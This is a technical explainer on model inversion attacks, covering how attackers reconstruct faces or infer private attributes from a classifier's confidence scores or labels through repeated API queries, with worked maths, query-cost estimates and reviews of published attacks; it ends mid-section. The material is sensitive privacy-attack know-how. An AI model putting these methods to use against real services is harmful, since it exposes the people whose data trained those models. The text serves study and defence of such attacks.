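# Model inversion by repeated queries: confidence scores compared with hard labels

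## What a prediction API reveals and what the attacker tries to recover

Model inversion is a family of attacks on the privacy of a machine-learning model's training data. The attacker has access to the trained model but not to that data, and uses the model's outputs to reconstruct an input typical of one of its classes, or to infer a private attribute of a person whose record was in the data. In the usual example, a company trains a face-recognition model to match photographs to names, and an attacker who knows only a name tries to produce a picture of that person's face.

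Companies often sell the use of a model through a prediction API, which accepts an input and returns the model's prediction without exposing the model itself. Some APIs return only a class label, such as a name. Many add a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how strongly the model favours a class. An attacker can send a guess, read the result, change the guess slightly and repeat until the query budget runs out. This budget is the number of calls the attacker can pay for or the operator allows.

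Hiding confidence scores may not stop model inversion. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart reconstructed faces from confidence scores and remarked in passing that this "would seem impossible" if the API returned only labels. But *Model Inversion Attacks*, a survey by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), lists three later attacks on image classifiers that need only labels. This leaves open how much the scores help an attacker and when labels are enough.

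### From an input to a label

To a classifier, an input x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. From these the model computes one number per class, the logit, which can take any value and is higher the more the input resembles what the model has learned to associate with that class. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁ to zₘ of the m classes into confidence scores:

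pₖ = e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₘ))

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. The model then outputs the label of the class with the highest score. Fredrikson and colleagues write this as two functions, one that computes the confidences and one that selects a label from them. The split is useful because an operator can publish either output. They noted that APIs commonly returned both in 2015.

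For example, a recogniser for four people, Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, might compute the logits 3, 2, 0.5 and −1 for a photograph. Softmax converts these to the scores 0.681, 0.251, 0.056 and 0.012, and the label is "Ana".

The scores determine the differences between the logits, since ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = zᵢ − zⱼ, but not the logits themselves, because adding the same constant to all four would leave the scores unchanged. An attacker who wants Dev's face and sees the unrounded scores can therefore calculate the margin, which is the target class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, here −4. The label contains almost none of this information, since it would be "Ana" whether Ana's score were 0.681 or 0.999, and whether Dev's score were close to hers or near zero.

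### What comes back from a query

Between the full list of scores (the confidence vector) and the bare label lie several intermediate kinds of answer. For the same photograph they look like this:

| The API returns | Answer to the query |
|---|---|
| Full confidence vector | Ana 0.681, Ben 0.251, Chloe 0.056, Dev 0.012 |
| Top few scores (here two) | Ana 0.681, Ben 0.251 |
| Top score only | Ana 0.681 |
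| Rounded scores (to the nearest 0.05) | Ana 0.70, Ben 0.25, Chloe 0.05, Dev 0.00 |
| Ranked labels | Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev |
| One label | Ana |

The order runs only roughly from most to least informative, because how useful each output is depends on which class the attacker is after. An exact top score is of little direct use to an attacker looking for Dev unless Dev ranks first. The rounded vector has an entry for Dev, but it stays at 0.00 until the true score reaches 0.025. A ranking without scores would show when Dev overtakes Chloe.

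Commercial services fall at different points on this scale. According to its documentation, AWS's API for image models that customers train themselves returns label names with confidences, but only for labels above a minimum confidence that the caller can set. For its general image-labelling service, AWS gives a default minimum of 55%, which would remove everyone but Ana from the example. Sample code in Google Cloud's *Predict for image classification* prints class names next to their confidences, and the parameter documentation in *package params* gives a default of ten predictions per image with a confidence threshold of zero. Those defaults would return the full vector for a model with four classes, but only the top one per cent of the list for a model with a thousand people.

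Papers mostly simplify this to a few cases. With score access, the attacker's queries return confidence scores, and with label-only access, they return only the predicted class. An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can compute anything the owner can. The term "black-box" causes some confusion because many inversion papers use it specifically for score access, while the attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines query access as receiving "labels or model confidences", so either would count.

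### A typical face or a private fact

Model inversion has two aims, which are different enough that results about one often don't carry over to the other. *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues, 2022) calls them typical instance reconstruction and attribute inference. In typical instance reconstruction, the attacker picks a class and tries to produce a typical input for it, such as a recognisable face for a name. The result need not match any particular training photograph. In attribute inference, the attacker has most of one person's record and wants a missing entry, such as a diagnosis or a survey answer. Only the exact value counts as success. NIST lists attribute inference as a separate attack and uses "model inversion" only for reconstructing representatives of a class.

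Mehnaz and colleagues also point out that typical instance reconstruction exploits the strong link between features and labels that makes a classifier good. A model that has learned the general appearance of a face without memorising any single photograph is probably still vulnerable, which makes the attack hard to prevent by better training alone.

Attribute inference came first. The term "model inversion" goes back to Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, a study of warfarin. Warfarin is a blood thinner whose proper dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of variants in two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. Medical researchers had published a method for predicting the dose by linear regression from these variants together with clinical and demographic data. The attack runs such a model backwards. The attacker knows a patient's stable dose and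 some background, such as age, race, height and weight, and also has the published frequency of each attribute in the dataset and a measure of how far the model's predictions tend to miss. The attacker then

1. fills in the patient's record with one candidate variant of the gene, and with every possible value of anything else unknown;
2. runs each completed record through the model and compares the predicted dose with the real one;
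3. weights each record by how likely an error of that size is, multiplied by how common its attribute values are;
4. adds up the weights for each variant and names the variant with the largest total.

VKORC1 comes in three combinations. Always guessing the most common one is right 36% of the time. The attack was up to 22 percentage points more accurate than that, about 5 points below a model that the researchers trained directly to predict the gene. CYP2C9 has six combinations, and neither the attack nor the directly trained model did better than guessing the most common one, so the limitation probably comes from linear models rather than the attack. For VKORC1, the attack was about 3 points more accurate on patients in the training data than on others. That gap is small compared with the 22-point gain over guessing, which suggests that the attacker mostly learned the general relation between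 gene and dose, and only a little that was specific to those patients.

The 2015 paper applied the same enumeration to decision trees built from survey answers. The attack took four API calls per person for one survey and two for the other. In the second survey, the private attribute was whether someone had watched pornography in the past year, and about 60% of the "yes" guesses were wrong. An attacker who could also see how many training records fell under each branch of the tree, and so compute a confidence, made no wrong "yes" guesses. This is weaker evidence for the value of graded information than it first appears, because the second attacker had white-box access and found fewer than 1% of the people who had answered yes. Mehnaz and colleagues later built one enumeration attack that uses confidence scores and another that uses only labels, and the two performed about equally well. Hiding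 the scores may therefore do very little to prevent attribute inference when there are only a handful of candidates.

### From trying every value to searching

Trying every possible input is infeasible for images. The face pictures in the 2015 paper have about 10,304 pixels, each with any value between 0 and 1. Even if every pixel were either black or white, the number of possible pictures would have 3,102 digits. A picture of just 100 black or white pixels has about 10^30 possibilities, and an attacker making a billion queries a second would need some 40 trillion years to try them all.

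Reconstruction therefore has to be a search, and the score gives it something to aim at. If t is the target class (the class whose typical input the attacker wants) and X the set of allowed inputs, the goal is

x* = arg max pₜ(x), over all x in X

or in words, the input to which the target model gives the highest score for the target class. Zhou and colleagues state a more general version, in which the attacker minimises L(f(x), y) + λR(x). Here L measures how far the model's output f(x) is from the desired output y, R is a penalty for inputs that don't look like natural images, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. With λ = 0 and L = −ln pₜ(x), this is the same problem as before, because the logarithm rises whenever the score does.

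An attacker with white-box access can compute exactly which change to every pixel would raise the target score fastest, but an attacker using an API has to estimate this from queries. The attacker starts with a guess, perhaps a plain grey image, and queries the API with it and with slightly altered versions of it. The attacker then moves the guess in the direction of the alterations that raised the target score, and queries again. The loop ends when the score is high enough, when it stops rising, or when the query budget runs out. These queries are called adaptive because each one can depend on all the earlier answers. Most of the services that Fredrikson and colleagues looked at charged per query, so a longer loop costs more.

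### Neighbouring attacks

The attack most easily confused with inversion is the adversarial example, an input altered, often only slightly, so that the model assigns it to a class the attacker chose while people still see the original content. For example, a photograph of Ana that the model labels "Dev" is an adversarial example if it still looks like Ana, whereas a successful inversion must produce an image that looks like Dev.

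Model inversion and adversarial-example attacks have different goals but use largely the same means. Someone who makes an adversarial example through an API must also find out, by queries alone, which changes to an input push it towards a given class. NIST divides the methods for this into score-based ones, which estimate gradients from confidence scores or logits, and decision-based ones, which use only the final label and often work along the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted label changes. Researchers developed much of this work for adversarial examples, and inversion attacks rely on the same ideas. NIST reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries for an adversarial example, but this figure does not transfer as easily to inversion. An adversarial-example attack usually starts with a real photograph and has to change it only slightly,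 while an inversion attack has to produce a face without a photograph to start from.

The overlap also means that a search over raw pixels guided only by the score can end in an image that scores very high but looks like noise. Zhou and colleagues report that this usually happens with pixel search on deep networks, which is why their formula includes the penalty R.

Several other attacks on trained models have different targets:

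- Membership inference asks whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker already has the record, so there is nothing to reconstruct.
- Model extraction, or model stealing, aims at the model itself. The attacker collects queries and answers and trains a copy that behaves like the original. NIST notes that extraction is often just a step towards another attack, and an inversion attacker can use it that way: a copy on the attacker's own computer has gradients that cost no API calls.
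- Gradient inversion belongs to federated learning and similar arrangements, in which several parties train one model together and share gradients, the proposed changes to its parameters, instead of their data. An eavesdropper who sees such a gradient searches for the inputs that would have produced it. In model inversion through an API nobody shares a gradient, and the one that the attacker wants is of another kind, since it describes how the score changes with the input and not how an error changes with the parameters.

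### Measuring success

The target model can give a high score to a meaningless image, so a high score is poor evidence that an inversion has worked. Researchers therefore train a separate evaluation classifier on the same people and report attack accuracy, the share of reconstructions that this classifier assigns to the intended class. If the attacker produces 1,000 faces and the evaluation classifier assigns 700 of them to the right person, attack accuracy is 70%. Zhou and colleagues stress that this measures whether another model can recognise a face, not whether its pixels match those of a real photograph. Even recognisability is in some doubt, because *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025) shows reconstructions that count as successes although they lack the target person's visual features.

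Most of the experiments use a few public face datasets, mainly CelebA, FaceScrub and FFHQ. Typically, one dataset stands in for the private training data and another provides public faces that the attacker may use, for instance to train a generator (a network that produces realistic images).

### A toy classifier

Real networks are too large for anyone to check the arithmetic by hand, so a much smaller model is useful for seeing what scores and labels each contribute. Let the input x be a list of 100 numbers, and let there be two classes, "target" and "other". The model computes

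s(x) = w·x − 4

where w is a fixed list of 100 numbers that the attacker doesn't know. The product w·x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and w has length 1, meaning that the squares of its entries add up to 1. The confidence score for the target class is

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(x)))

and the label is "target" when s is above 0, which is when p is above 0.5. This is softmax with two classes, one with the logit s and the other with the logit 0, so s is also the margin.

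In this model, w corresponds to the face. It holds the pattern that the model associates with the target class, and moving x in the direction of w raises the score more than moving it the same distance in any other direction. No input is best, because p keeps rising towards 1 as x moves further along w, so the attacker needs to find the direction of w.

Suppose the attacker starts with x = 0, a list of 100 zeros. Then s = −4, the score is 0.0180 and the label is "other". A step of length 0.1 along w raises s to −3.9 and the score to 0.0198. With score access, the attacker sees this small rise and knows the step helped. With label-only access, the attacker can't tell whether it helped, because the label is "other" for every input within a distance of 4 from the starting point.

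## Estimating a gradient from confidence scores

An attacker can work out the toy classifier's w by trying steps in directions chosen without knowing w and seeing how the score changes with each. This works even at the starting point, far from the decision boundary.

With white-box access, the attacker would compute the gradient instead. The gradient of the score, written ∇pₜ(x), has one entry for each number in the input. Each entry is the rate at which the target score rises as that number increases, and together they give the direction in which the score rises fastest. Gradient ascent moves the guess a short way in that direction, recomputes the gradient and moves again. In the toy classifier the gradient is p(1 − p)w, or 0.0177w at the starting point, so anyone who knows the gradient also knows the direction of w.

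### One input at a time

The simplest gradient estimate changes one input by a small amount σ (the probe size) and divides the change in score by σ:

gᵢ = (pₜ(x + σeᵢ) − pₜ(x)) / σ

Here eᵢ is a list with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. This is a forward finite difference. With d inputs it takes d + 1 queries, one for the current guess and one for each changed input. A central difference probes on both sides of the guess and takes 2d queries:

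gᵢ = (pₜ(x + σeᵢ) − pₜ(x − σeᵢ)) / 2σ

The central difference is more accurate because the score's curvature raises or lowers both probes by about the same amount, so subtracting one from the other cancels most of the effect. For example, at the toy classifier's starting point, the score rises along w at a rate of 0.01766. A step of 0.1 raises the score from 0.0180 to 0.0198, and a forward difference gives a rate of 0.0185, which is 5% too high. A central difference with the same step gives 0.01769.

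Suppose, for example, that each of the 100 entries of w is either 0.1 or −0.1. Raising one input by 0.1 changes s by only 0.01. The score goes from 0.01799 to 0.01816 if that entry of w is positive, and to 0.01781 if it is negative. After 200 queries, the attacker has tested every input in both directions and knows the sign of every entry of w, even though it has never seen the label "target".

The toy classifier is unusually easy to attack because its gradient points the same way everywhere, so the attacker needs only one estimate and one long step along it. In a neural network, the direction changes as the guess moves, so the attacker needs a new estimate at every step. For a picture with 10,304 pixels, each central-difference estimate takes 20,608 queries.

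### Random directions

Another way is to change all the inputs at once, at random, and learn a little about every one of them from each pair of queries. The attacker

1. draws a list u of d random numbers from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1);
2. queries the model at x + σu and at x − σu;
3. multiplies u by the difference between the two scores, divided by 2σ;
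4. repeats this with N fresh lists and averages the results.

As a formula,

g = (1/N) Σ [(pₜ(x + σuⱼ) − pₜ(x − σuⱼ)) / 2σ] uⱼ, summed over j = 1 to N

The method comes from *Natural Evolution Strategies* (NES; Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues, 2011), which presented a general way to optimise a function that one can evaluate but not differentiate. The full version of NES also adjusts the spread and shape of the random steps. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) kept the spread fixed, added the pairing of u with −u, and trained programs to play Atari games and make simulated figures walk. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) applied this version to image classifiers to make adversarial examples.

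For small σ, the difference in score divided by 2σ is close to ∇pₜ·u, the slope of the score along u. Multiplying u by this slope gives a vector that points partly uphill even when u points partly downhill, because the slope is then negative and reverses u. As these vectors are averaged, their uphill parts accumulate, while their sideways parts point in random directions and gradually cancel. The entries of u are independent and have variance 1, so the average of (∇pₜ·u)u over all possible u is exactly ∇pₜ.

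If σ is not small, the method estimates the gradient of a slightly different function. Define the blurred score as the average score over random inputs near x:

p̄(x) = E[pₜ(x + σu)] = ∫ pₜ(y) φ(y − x) dy

where E means the average over u, y stands for x + σu, and φ is the bell-shaped density of the random step σu. In the integral, x appears only inside φ. One can therefore differentiate the blurred score by differentiating φ, whose formula everyone knows, and leave the unknown function pₜ alone. The gradient of φ(y − x) with respect to x is φ(y − x)(y − x)/σ², and y − x is σu, so

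∇p̄(x) = E[pₜ(x + σu) u] / σ

Since u and −u are equally likely, replacing pₜ(x + σu) with half the difference between the scores at x + σu and x − σu leaves the average unchanged and gives the estimator above. This estimator is unbiased for the gradient of the blurred score at any probe size, even where the score itself has no gradient because of a corner or jump.

The subtraction doesn't change the average, but it greatly reduces the noise. At the starting point of the toy classifier with σ = 0.1, a single unpaired probe contributes a vector of length about 1.8, while the gradient has length 0.0177. Most of that vector comes from the score's overall level of 0.018, which is unrelated to direction. Pairing cuts the length to about 0.18. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (Berahas, Cao and colleagues, 2019) points out that the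 noise in the unpaired form grows without limit as σ shrinks. Pairing also prevents this.

### Probe size and number of probes

A large probe measures the score too far from the current guess, and a small one produces a difference so slight that any error in the scores can swamp it. Berahas and colleagues put both effects into one bound. If no score is off by more than ε, and M limits how quickly the curvature of the score changes, the error of a central-difference gradient is at most

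√d (Mσ²/6 + ε/σ)

The first term grows with the probe size σ while the second shrinks, and their sum is smallest at σ = (3ε/M)^(1/3). For the toy classifier, M is 1/8, so the best probe size is about 0.1 when the scores have errors of up to 0.00005. An attacker doesn't know M for a real model and has to find a workable σ by trial and error.

The bound also covers exact scores, where ε = 0. The attacker can then make σ as small as the computer's arithmetic allows, which makes finite differences almost perfect. Estimates from random directions stay noisy, because the parts of the u's perpendicular to the gradient cancel only on average. More probes reduce this noise, but a smaller σ does not. The blur shrinks only with σ, so a million probes with a large σ give a very precise estimate of the blurred function's gradient instead of the original function's.

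For the toy classifier, with N pairs of exact scores and a small σ, the part of the estimate along w settles near its true value, and the part perpendicular to w is about √(99/N) times as long. The estimate is about 85° away from w with one pair, 45° with a hundred, and about 17° with a thousand. Finite differences would have found w almost exactly with 200 queries, the number needed for a hundred pairs.

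The same σ can produce a small probe in one method and a large one in the other. A random u in 100 dimensions has length about 10, so a random probe with σ = 0.1 moves the guess by about 1. For a fixed σ, this distance grows with the square root of the dimension.

### How the cost grows with dimension

The standard result comes from *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (Nesterov, 2011), which proved that on smooth convex functions a search with one random direction per step usually needs at most d times as many steps as ordinary gradient descent. A convex function is bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys where a search could get stuck. The later journal version, by Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny, gives the same factor.

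Random directions need many more steps than finite differences, but each step takes only two queries instead of d + 1 or 2d. The total number of queries therefore grows in proportion to d with either method. In Nesterov's numerical test on a quadratic function, d random steps achieved about a quarter as much as one exact gradient step. He attributed the factor of four to a cautious step length that his proof required.

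Later theory has not removed the dependence on dimension. According to *Gradient-Free Methods for Stochastic Convex Optimization with Stochastic Functional Constraints* (2026), most modern analyses still work with a blurred function. For one common class of convex problems, the number of function calls grows in proportion to d, but the number of successive rounds grows only as the fourth root of d. An attacker who can send thousands of queries at once may therefore finish much sooner, but still needs the same total number of queries.

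These guarantees hold for inverting softmax regression, the simplest kind of face classifier, if the attacker minimises −ln pₜ(x), because that function is convex. They do not hold for deep networks. For functions that aren't convex, Nesterov could only bound the number of steps needed to reach a point where the gradient is nearly zero, and that point might be a featureless image that the model scores near zero for the target class. *Minimisation of Quasar-Convex Functions Using Random Zeroth-Order Oracles* (2025) describes the guarantees for this kind of method as still largely limited to these cases, and extends them to one further class of functions.

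Researchers also disagree about whether random directions save any queries. Ilyas and colleagues report that their attack needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks, such as one that took finite differences pixel by pixel. Berahas and colleagues conclude that random directions have no theoretical or practical advantage in standard optimisation, since matching the accuracy of finite differences takes at least about d of them. (Random directions at right angles to one another avoid the problem, and d of those do as well as finite differences.)

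I think both can be right, because an adversarial example doesn't need an accurate gradient. -- 

To make an adversarial example, any direction that points even slightly uphill is good enough, and sideways noise does no harm as long as the label changes and the image still looks like the original. In an inversion, that noise ends up in the reconstructed picture. On the toy classifier, a search can push the score past 0.5 while most of x is still random. The comparison by Ilyas and colleagues also isn't a clean test of the estimator, because the two attacks used the gradient differently.

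The problem can also be easier than its number of inputs suggests. Salimans and colleagues argue that difficulty depends on the problem's intrinsic dimension. In their example, duplicating every input to a linear model doubles the number of parameters but makes the model no harder to fit. Neighbouring pixels in a face also tend to vary together, so a face has far fewer independent features than pixels. An attacker benefits only by searching over those features instead of individual pixels.

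### MI-Face, the first face reconstruction

The 2015 attack by Fredrikson and colleagues, called MI-Face, is gradient descent on a cost of 1 minus the target score. There is room in the cost for an extra term if the attacker knows something else about the person, such as a blurred photograph, but the reconstruction experiments set it to zero. The attack works as follows:

1. Start from an image of zeros, which is plain black.
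2. Compute the gradient of the cost and move the image against it, with a step size of 0.1.
3. Optionally clean up the image.
4. Stop after 5,000 steps, or when the cost has failed to improve for 100 steps, or when it falls to a set threshold, and return the image with the lowest cost.

The paper gives the threshold as 0.99. This is puzzling because the cost function is already below that, at 0.975, when the scores are split evenly among 40 people. *Model Inversion MIFace*, a current implementation in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, keeps the step size, the 100-step window and the 0.99 threshold, but raises the limit to 10,000 steps. It works only with classifiers that expose their gradients.

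The researchers used a set of 400 black-and-white photographs from AT&T's laboratory in Cambridge, ten each of 40 people. They trained on seven photographs per person and kept three for validation. There were three target models:

- softmax regression, which computes each person's logit directly from the pixels, with an error rate of 7.5%;
- a multilayer perceptron, a network with one hidden layer of 3,000 units, with an error rate of 4.2%;
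- a stacked denoising autoencoder, with hidden layers of 1,000 and 300 units that first learn to compress and restore images, and an error rate of 3.3%.

For the autoencoder, the attack searched over the compressed codes of the first hidden layer instead of pixels. After every step, it decoded the image, removed noise, sharpened it and encoded it again. This made the result noticeably cleaner, but it requires access to the model's layers.

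To test whether people could recognise the results, the researchers reconstructed all 40 faces and hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw a reconstruction next to five real photographs and either picked the matching person or answered that the person wasn't there. The target was among the five in 80% of the trials. The study reports the share of correct answers across all trials ("overall"), in trials where the target was present ("identified"), and in trials where the target was absent ("excluded").

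Softmax regression gave the most recognisable faces, with 75% overall accuracy and an identified rate of up to 87%. Random guessing among six answers would be right about 17% of the time. The perceptron produced only faint outlines and the autoencoder blurrier images, but workers still did at least twice as well as chance on both. The paper also reports that skilled workers picked the right person from softmax reconstructions nearly 95% of the time, but "skilled" meant having completed at least five of the tasks with at least 75% accuracy, so the selection raises this figure.

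These accuracy figures all come from attacks that used exact gradients, which require white-box access. They show that the models held recognisable faces, but not that an attacker could have extracted those faces through an API.

### The same attack with scores alone

Fredrikson and colleagues then replaced the exact gradient with a numerical approximation computed with scipy, a standard scientific software library. On softmax regression, the reconstructions looked identical to the white-box ones and took about a minute each. For the other two models, the researchers estimated that each reconstruction would take 50 to 80 days.

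The estimate follows from figures in the paper. Each numerical gradient took on the order of 2d calls, or 20,608 for 10,304 pixels, and each call took about 70 milliseconds. One gradient therefore took about 24 minutes. Multiplying by the average number of steps in the white-box attack gives the last two columns:

| Target model | White-box steps | White-box time | Calls with scores only | Time at 70 ms a call |
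|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 5.6 | 1.4 seconds | 115,000 | 2.2 hours |
| Multilayer perceptron | 3,096 | 22 minutes | 64 million | 52 days |
| Denoising autoencoder | 4,729 | 12 minutes | 97 million | 79 days |

The two larger models match the published range well, but softmax regression doesn't, since 115,000 calls in a minute works out to only about half a millisecond per call. The 70 milliseconds must therefore apply only to the larger models.

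The figure for the autoencoder combines numbers from two searches. Its 4,729 steps come from the search over 1,000 compressed codes, while the 20,608 calls per step assume a search over pixels. If the attacker could search the codes with scores alone, each step would take 2,000 calls and the attack would take about 8 days. But an attacker with only an API doesn't have the encoder, and nobody knows whether a search over pixels would take the same number of steps.

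An attacker could also shorten the days of querying by sending all the queries for one gradient in parallel, since they are independent. The number of calls is a bigger obstacle. Ilyas and colleagues quote a price of $2.40 per thousand queries for a commercial image API in 2018. At that price, the perceptron attack would cost about $153,000 per face and the autoencoder attack about $234,000.

Searching over fewer numbers takes far fewer queries. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) describes each face as an average face plus a weighted mixture of 1,024 patterns computed from public photographs. The attack searches over the weights, using one random direction and two queries per step. It makes ten short trial runs and continues from the best one, taking about 20,000 steps, or 40,000 queries,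 per face. Two central-difference gradients over 10,304 pixels would take slightly more queries than that. At the 2018 price, the attack would cost about $96 per face.

The attacked systems return a similarity score, which measures how closely an image matches one enrolled person, and the search uses this score as it would a classifier's confidence. Razzhigaev and colleagues tested the reconstructions on pairs of photographs from a standard collection. They replaced one photograph in each matching pair with a reconstruction, then used face-recognition software to classify whether the two images showed the same person. The model that had supplied the scores was 99.78% accurate, compared with 99.83% on the real photographs. A second model, which the attack had never queried, was 92.23% accurate, compared with 99.18% on the real photographs.

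The gap suggests that part of the reconstruction fits peculiarities of the attacked model and not the person's face. Longer searches widened the gap. The attacked model's similarity score was still rising after 45,000 steps, while the second model's levelled off after 20,000 to 25,000 and sometimes fell. Beyond that point, a more exact gradient would probably only help the attacker fit the attacked model's peculiarities.

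### Searching without a gradient

An attacker can also use the scores only to pick the best of several candidates. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) lists this kind of random search and gradient estimation as the two common approaches to score-based adversarial attacks. The survey *Recent Theoretical Advances in Non-Convex Optimization* (2020) counts random search among the oldest methods of optimising from function values alone.

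In the simplest version, hill climbing, the attacker makes a random change to the guess and keeps it only if the score rises. Evolutionary search extends this to a batch of candidates, keeping those with the highest scores and altering or combining them to produce the next batch. Razzhigaev and colleagues note that older hill-climbing attacks on face recognition often gave blurry results.

Hill climbing generally needs π/2 times as many queries as the random-direction estimate for the same accuracy, or 57% more, because it ignores the size of the differences in score. A change that points well along w counts no more than one that barely helps. On the toy classifier, with random changes of length 0.1, about half of the changes raise the score, and after some 1,000 queries the guess reaches the decision boundary, about 29° away from the direction of w. The random-direction estimate gets to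 about 24° with the same number of queries.

That is a modest disadvantage, and it suggests that most of what the attacker learns from a pair of scores is which one is higher. The toy classifier is a favourable case, though, because its slope never changes direction. On a curved score, the differences shrink near a peak, so a gradient method can use them to shorten its steps. A hill climber has only the rise in failed changes to guide its step length.

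Ignoring the size of the differences between scores can be an advantage. Wierstra and colleagues replace the scores in each batch with weights that depend only on their ranking, so the search behaves the same whether it uses the score, its logarithm or any other function that preserves the order. Salimans and colleagues also use rankings, because a few extreme values could otherwise dominate the average and because rankings made their search less likely to settle early on a poor solution.

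Searching by confidence score can also help an attacker who has the model itself. Some operators store a network's parameters as small integers to save memory, and the rounding inside such a model has a slope of zero almost everywhere. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) found that a white-box attack on palm-print classifiers got no usable gradient from models stored this way. An evolutionary search needs only the confidence vector, so the missing gradient would not stop it.

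## What makes a score smooth enough to follow

A search by scores works only if a small change to the guess alters the target score by an amount the attacker can measure. The direction found at one step must also remain useful at the next. Both depend on how smooth the score is near the current guess. Write ‖x − y‖ for the distance between two inputs. A score is smooth enough to follow if it meets three conditions:

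- Nearby inputs get nearby scores, so |pₜ(x) − pₜ(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for some fixed number L. This is a Lipschitz bound, and it means that the slope is nowhere steeper than L.
- The slope itself changes slowly, so ‖∇pₜ(x) − ∇pₜ(y)‖ ≤ K‖x − y‖ for some fixed K.
- The slope is large enough to detect. If each score can be off by as much as ε, two probes along a direction v of length 1 must satisfy |pₜ(x + σv) − pₜ(x − σv)| > 2ε.

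By "smooth", mathematicians usually mean only the first two conditions, and a score of zero everywhere meets both. The toy classifier also meets them everywhere, with L = 0.25 and K ≈ 0.096. Whether the attacker can detect its slope depends on the current input. At the starting point, where s = −4, probes with σ = 0.1 along w differ by about 0.0035, so the attacker can tolerate errors of up to 0.0018. At s = −10, the same probes differ by only 0.000009.

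Some models have a slope that is large but unsteady. Label smoothing trains a classifier towards a target slightly below 1 for the right class and slightly above 0 for the others. Negative label smoothing instead uses a target above 1 for the right class and slightly negative targets for the others. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023) found that during an inversion attack on a model trained with negative label smoothing, the gradients at consecutive steps were not very similar. The direction that helped at one step was therefore a poor guide to the next.

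### Calibration and content

Smoothness is different from calibration. A model is calibrated if its scores match true frequencies, so that of the photographs it scores 0.8 for Ana, 80% show her. Calibration concerns averages over many photographs and does not limit how scores change between neighbouring inputs. A model that gave each of 1,000 equally common people a score of 0.001 for every photograph would be perfectly calibrated, but an attacker could learn nothing from its scores.

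Poor calibration can still make a slope hard to detect. Tripling the toy classifier's logit makes it overconfident. The labels and the direction of the gradient stay the same, but the slope at the starting point falls from 0.0177 to 0.000018.

A smooth score can also lead an attacker to a useless image. If all of Dev's training photographs were overexposed, a recogniser might give Dev a higher score for any brighter picture. An attacker could easily follow the rising score and end up with an entirely white image.

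### Saturation near 0 and 1

Differentiating the toy classifier's score, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), gives

dp/ds = e^(−s) / (1 + e^(−s))² = p(1 − p)

because 1 − p equals e^(−s)/(1 + e^(−s)). This is the factor p(1 − p) in the gradient from the previous section. It peaks at 0.25 on the decision boundary and vanishes as p approaches 0 or 1. This flattening at both ends is called saturation.

The slope of the score's logarithm with respect to the logit s is p(1 − p)/p = 1 − p, which stays close to 1 when p is small and approaches 0 only near p = 1. The logit itself has a slope of 1 everywhere.

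| s | Score p | Slope of p | Slope of ln p | Slope of s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 0.99995 | 1 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 1 |

MI-Face minimised 1 − pₜ, whose slope is close to zero at both the start and the end of a search. Many later attacks minimise the cross-entropy loss, −ln pₜ, whose slope is close to zero only at the end.

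Taking the logarithm of p lengthens the steps of gradient ascent but does not reveal a change that was too small to detect. With a step size of 1, a step from s = −10 moves the guess by 0.000045 if it follows p and by almost 1 if it follows ln p. But an error of ε in p becomes an error of about ε/p in ln p, so the logarithm enlarges the error by the same factor as the slope.

When p is near 1, an attacker who receives the whole confidence vector can use the other classes' scores. These scores are tiny but still differ from one another, so the attacker can calculate the margin as before. This works only if the API doesn't round them to zero.

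### Objectives designed to keep the gradient alive

The table shows how quickly three possible objectives change as each person's logit rises, for the earlier photograph that the recogniser labelled "Ana". Dev is still the target class. The attacker minimises the objective, so a negative entry means the attacker tries to raise that logit.

| Objective | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
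| Cross-entropy, −ln pₜ | 0.681 | 0.251 | 0.056 | −0.988 |
| Max-margin, highest other logit − zₜ | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Logit maximisation, −zₜ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Once Dev's score reaches 0.999, no entry in the cross-entropy row is larger than 0.001 in magnitude, while the other two rows still contain a −1 for Dev. *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the max-margin loss to inversion for this reason. In its white-box attacks on 100 people from CelebA, the cross-entropy gradient quickly fell to zero, while the max-margin gradient stayed fairly steady and the target logit kept rising. But the constant entries remove only the saturation that softmax causes, and the logits can still respond weakly to the pixels.

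Another remedy is the Poincaré loss, which Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Plug & Play Attacks*. It divides the logits by the sum of their absolute values to get a vector u, and measures how far u is from a vector v that has 0.9999 for the target class and 0 elsewhere:

d(u, v) = arcosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)))

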